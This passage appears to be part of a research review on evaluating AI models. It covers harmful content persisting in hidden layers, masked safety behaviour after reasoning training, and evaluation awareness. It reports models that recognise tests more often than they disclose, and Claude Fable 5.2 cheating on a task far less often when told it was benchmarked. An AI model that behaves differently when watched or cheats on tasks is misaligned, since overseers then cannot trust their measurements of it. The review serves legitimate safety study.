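Researchers can also look inside the model for harmful content that its outputs don't show. *Who's asking?*, a 2024 study, found that such content could persist in a model's hidden layers even when its reply was safe. The researchers recovered it by decoding from earlier layers, which means turning activations from partway through the network into text. Whether the model gave harmful information also depended strongly on what kind of person it took the user to be, and steering changed this more effectively than prompting did.

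A model can therefore produce safe output and still contain harmful content. But a model needs some representation of a dangerous request to refuse it, just as a doctor has to know what a poison does. To show that a malicious persona remains, a researcher would have to find activations linked to a malicious speaker and show that changing them brings the speaker back more easily than in a control.

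*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of such a test, though here the hidden trait is safe behaviour. The models had become less safe after training on long chains of reasoning. Two of them gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench. Adding safety reminders or examples to the prompt reduced the rates to between 17% and 34%. This alone is weak evidence that the old safety behaviour had survived, because a model that follows instructions might become more careful after any reminder.

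Li and colleagues then disabled the neurons that mattered most for reasoning, except those that also mattered on a set of safety examples. The models became clearly safer, while disabling a random 20% of neurons made no difference to safety. They conclude that reasoning training had masked the safety behaviour without removing it. But the models may instead have become safer because they were less able to work out a harmful answer. The random test doesn't fully rule this out, because disabling random neurons may not affect reasoning in the same way.

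If post-training can mask a good trait this way, it could presumably mask a bad one too. The same design would work for a malicious persona. Researchers would disable the parts of the network that post-training strengthened most, then compare how often the persona appears with how often it appears after random damage.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using Llama-3.3-70B's activations. The classifier also correctly identified existing safety tests as tests, so the model has the information it would need to treat them differently.

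Oversight in general appears to be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system.

A model can recognise that it is being evaluated more often than it says so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites earlier tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

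To see how much this could matter, let s be the share of test prompts that a model recognises as tests, and suppose it never misbehaves on those. If it otherwise behaves as it would in use, then

$$p_{\text{measured}} = (1-s)\,p_{\text{use}}$$

With s at 80%, as for Opus 4.6, the measured rate would be five times too low. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. This is a worst case, because a model may suspect a test and still behave normally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape some choice the model made, but the report gives little indication of how large the effect was or in which direction.

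peralice (2026) did measure an effect in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

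peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it used a single, rather artificial task. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, whatever the model concluded about being tested. But if the effect is real, a tester who used only labelled benchmarks would have underestimated cheating on this task by a factor of about five.

Testers can reduce the problem by taking prompts from real use. They can then run a classifier like the one Nguyen and colleagues built on the model's activations, to check that the model doesn't represent those prompts as tests. They can also give the model the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and report both rates. For a persona with a rate of one in a million, they would need to use a method such as importance sampling on both versions of the prompt.
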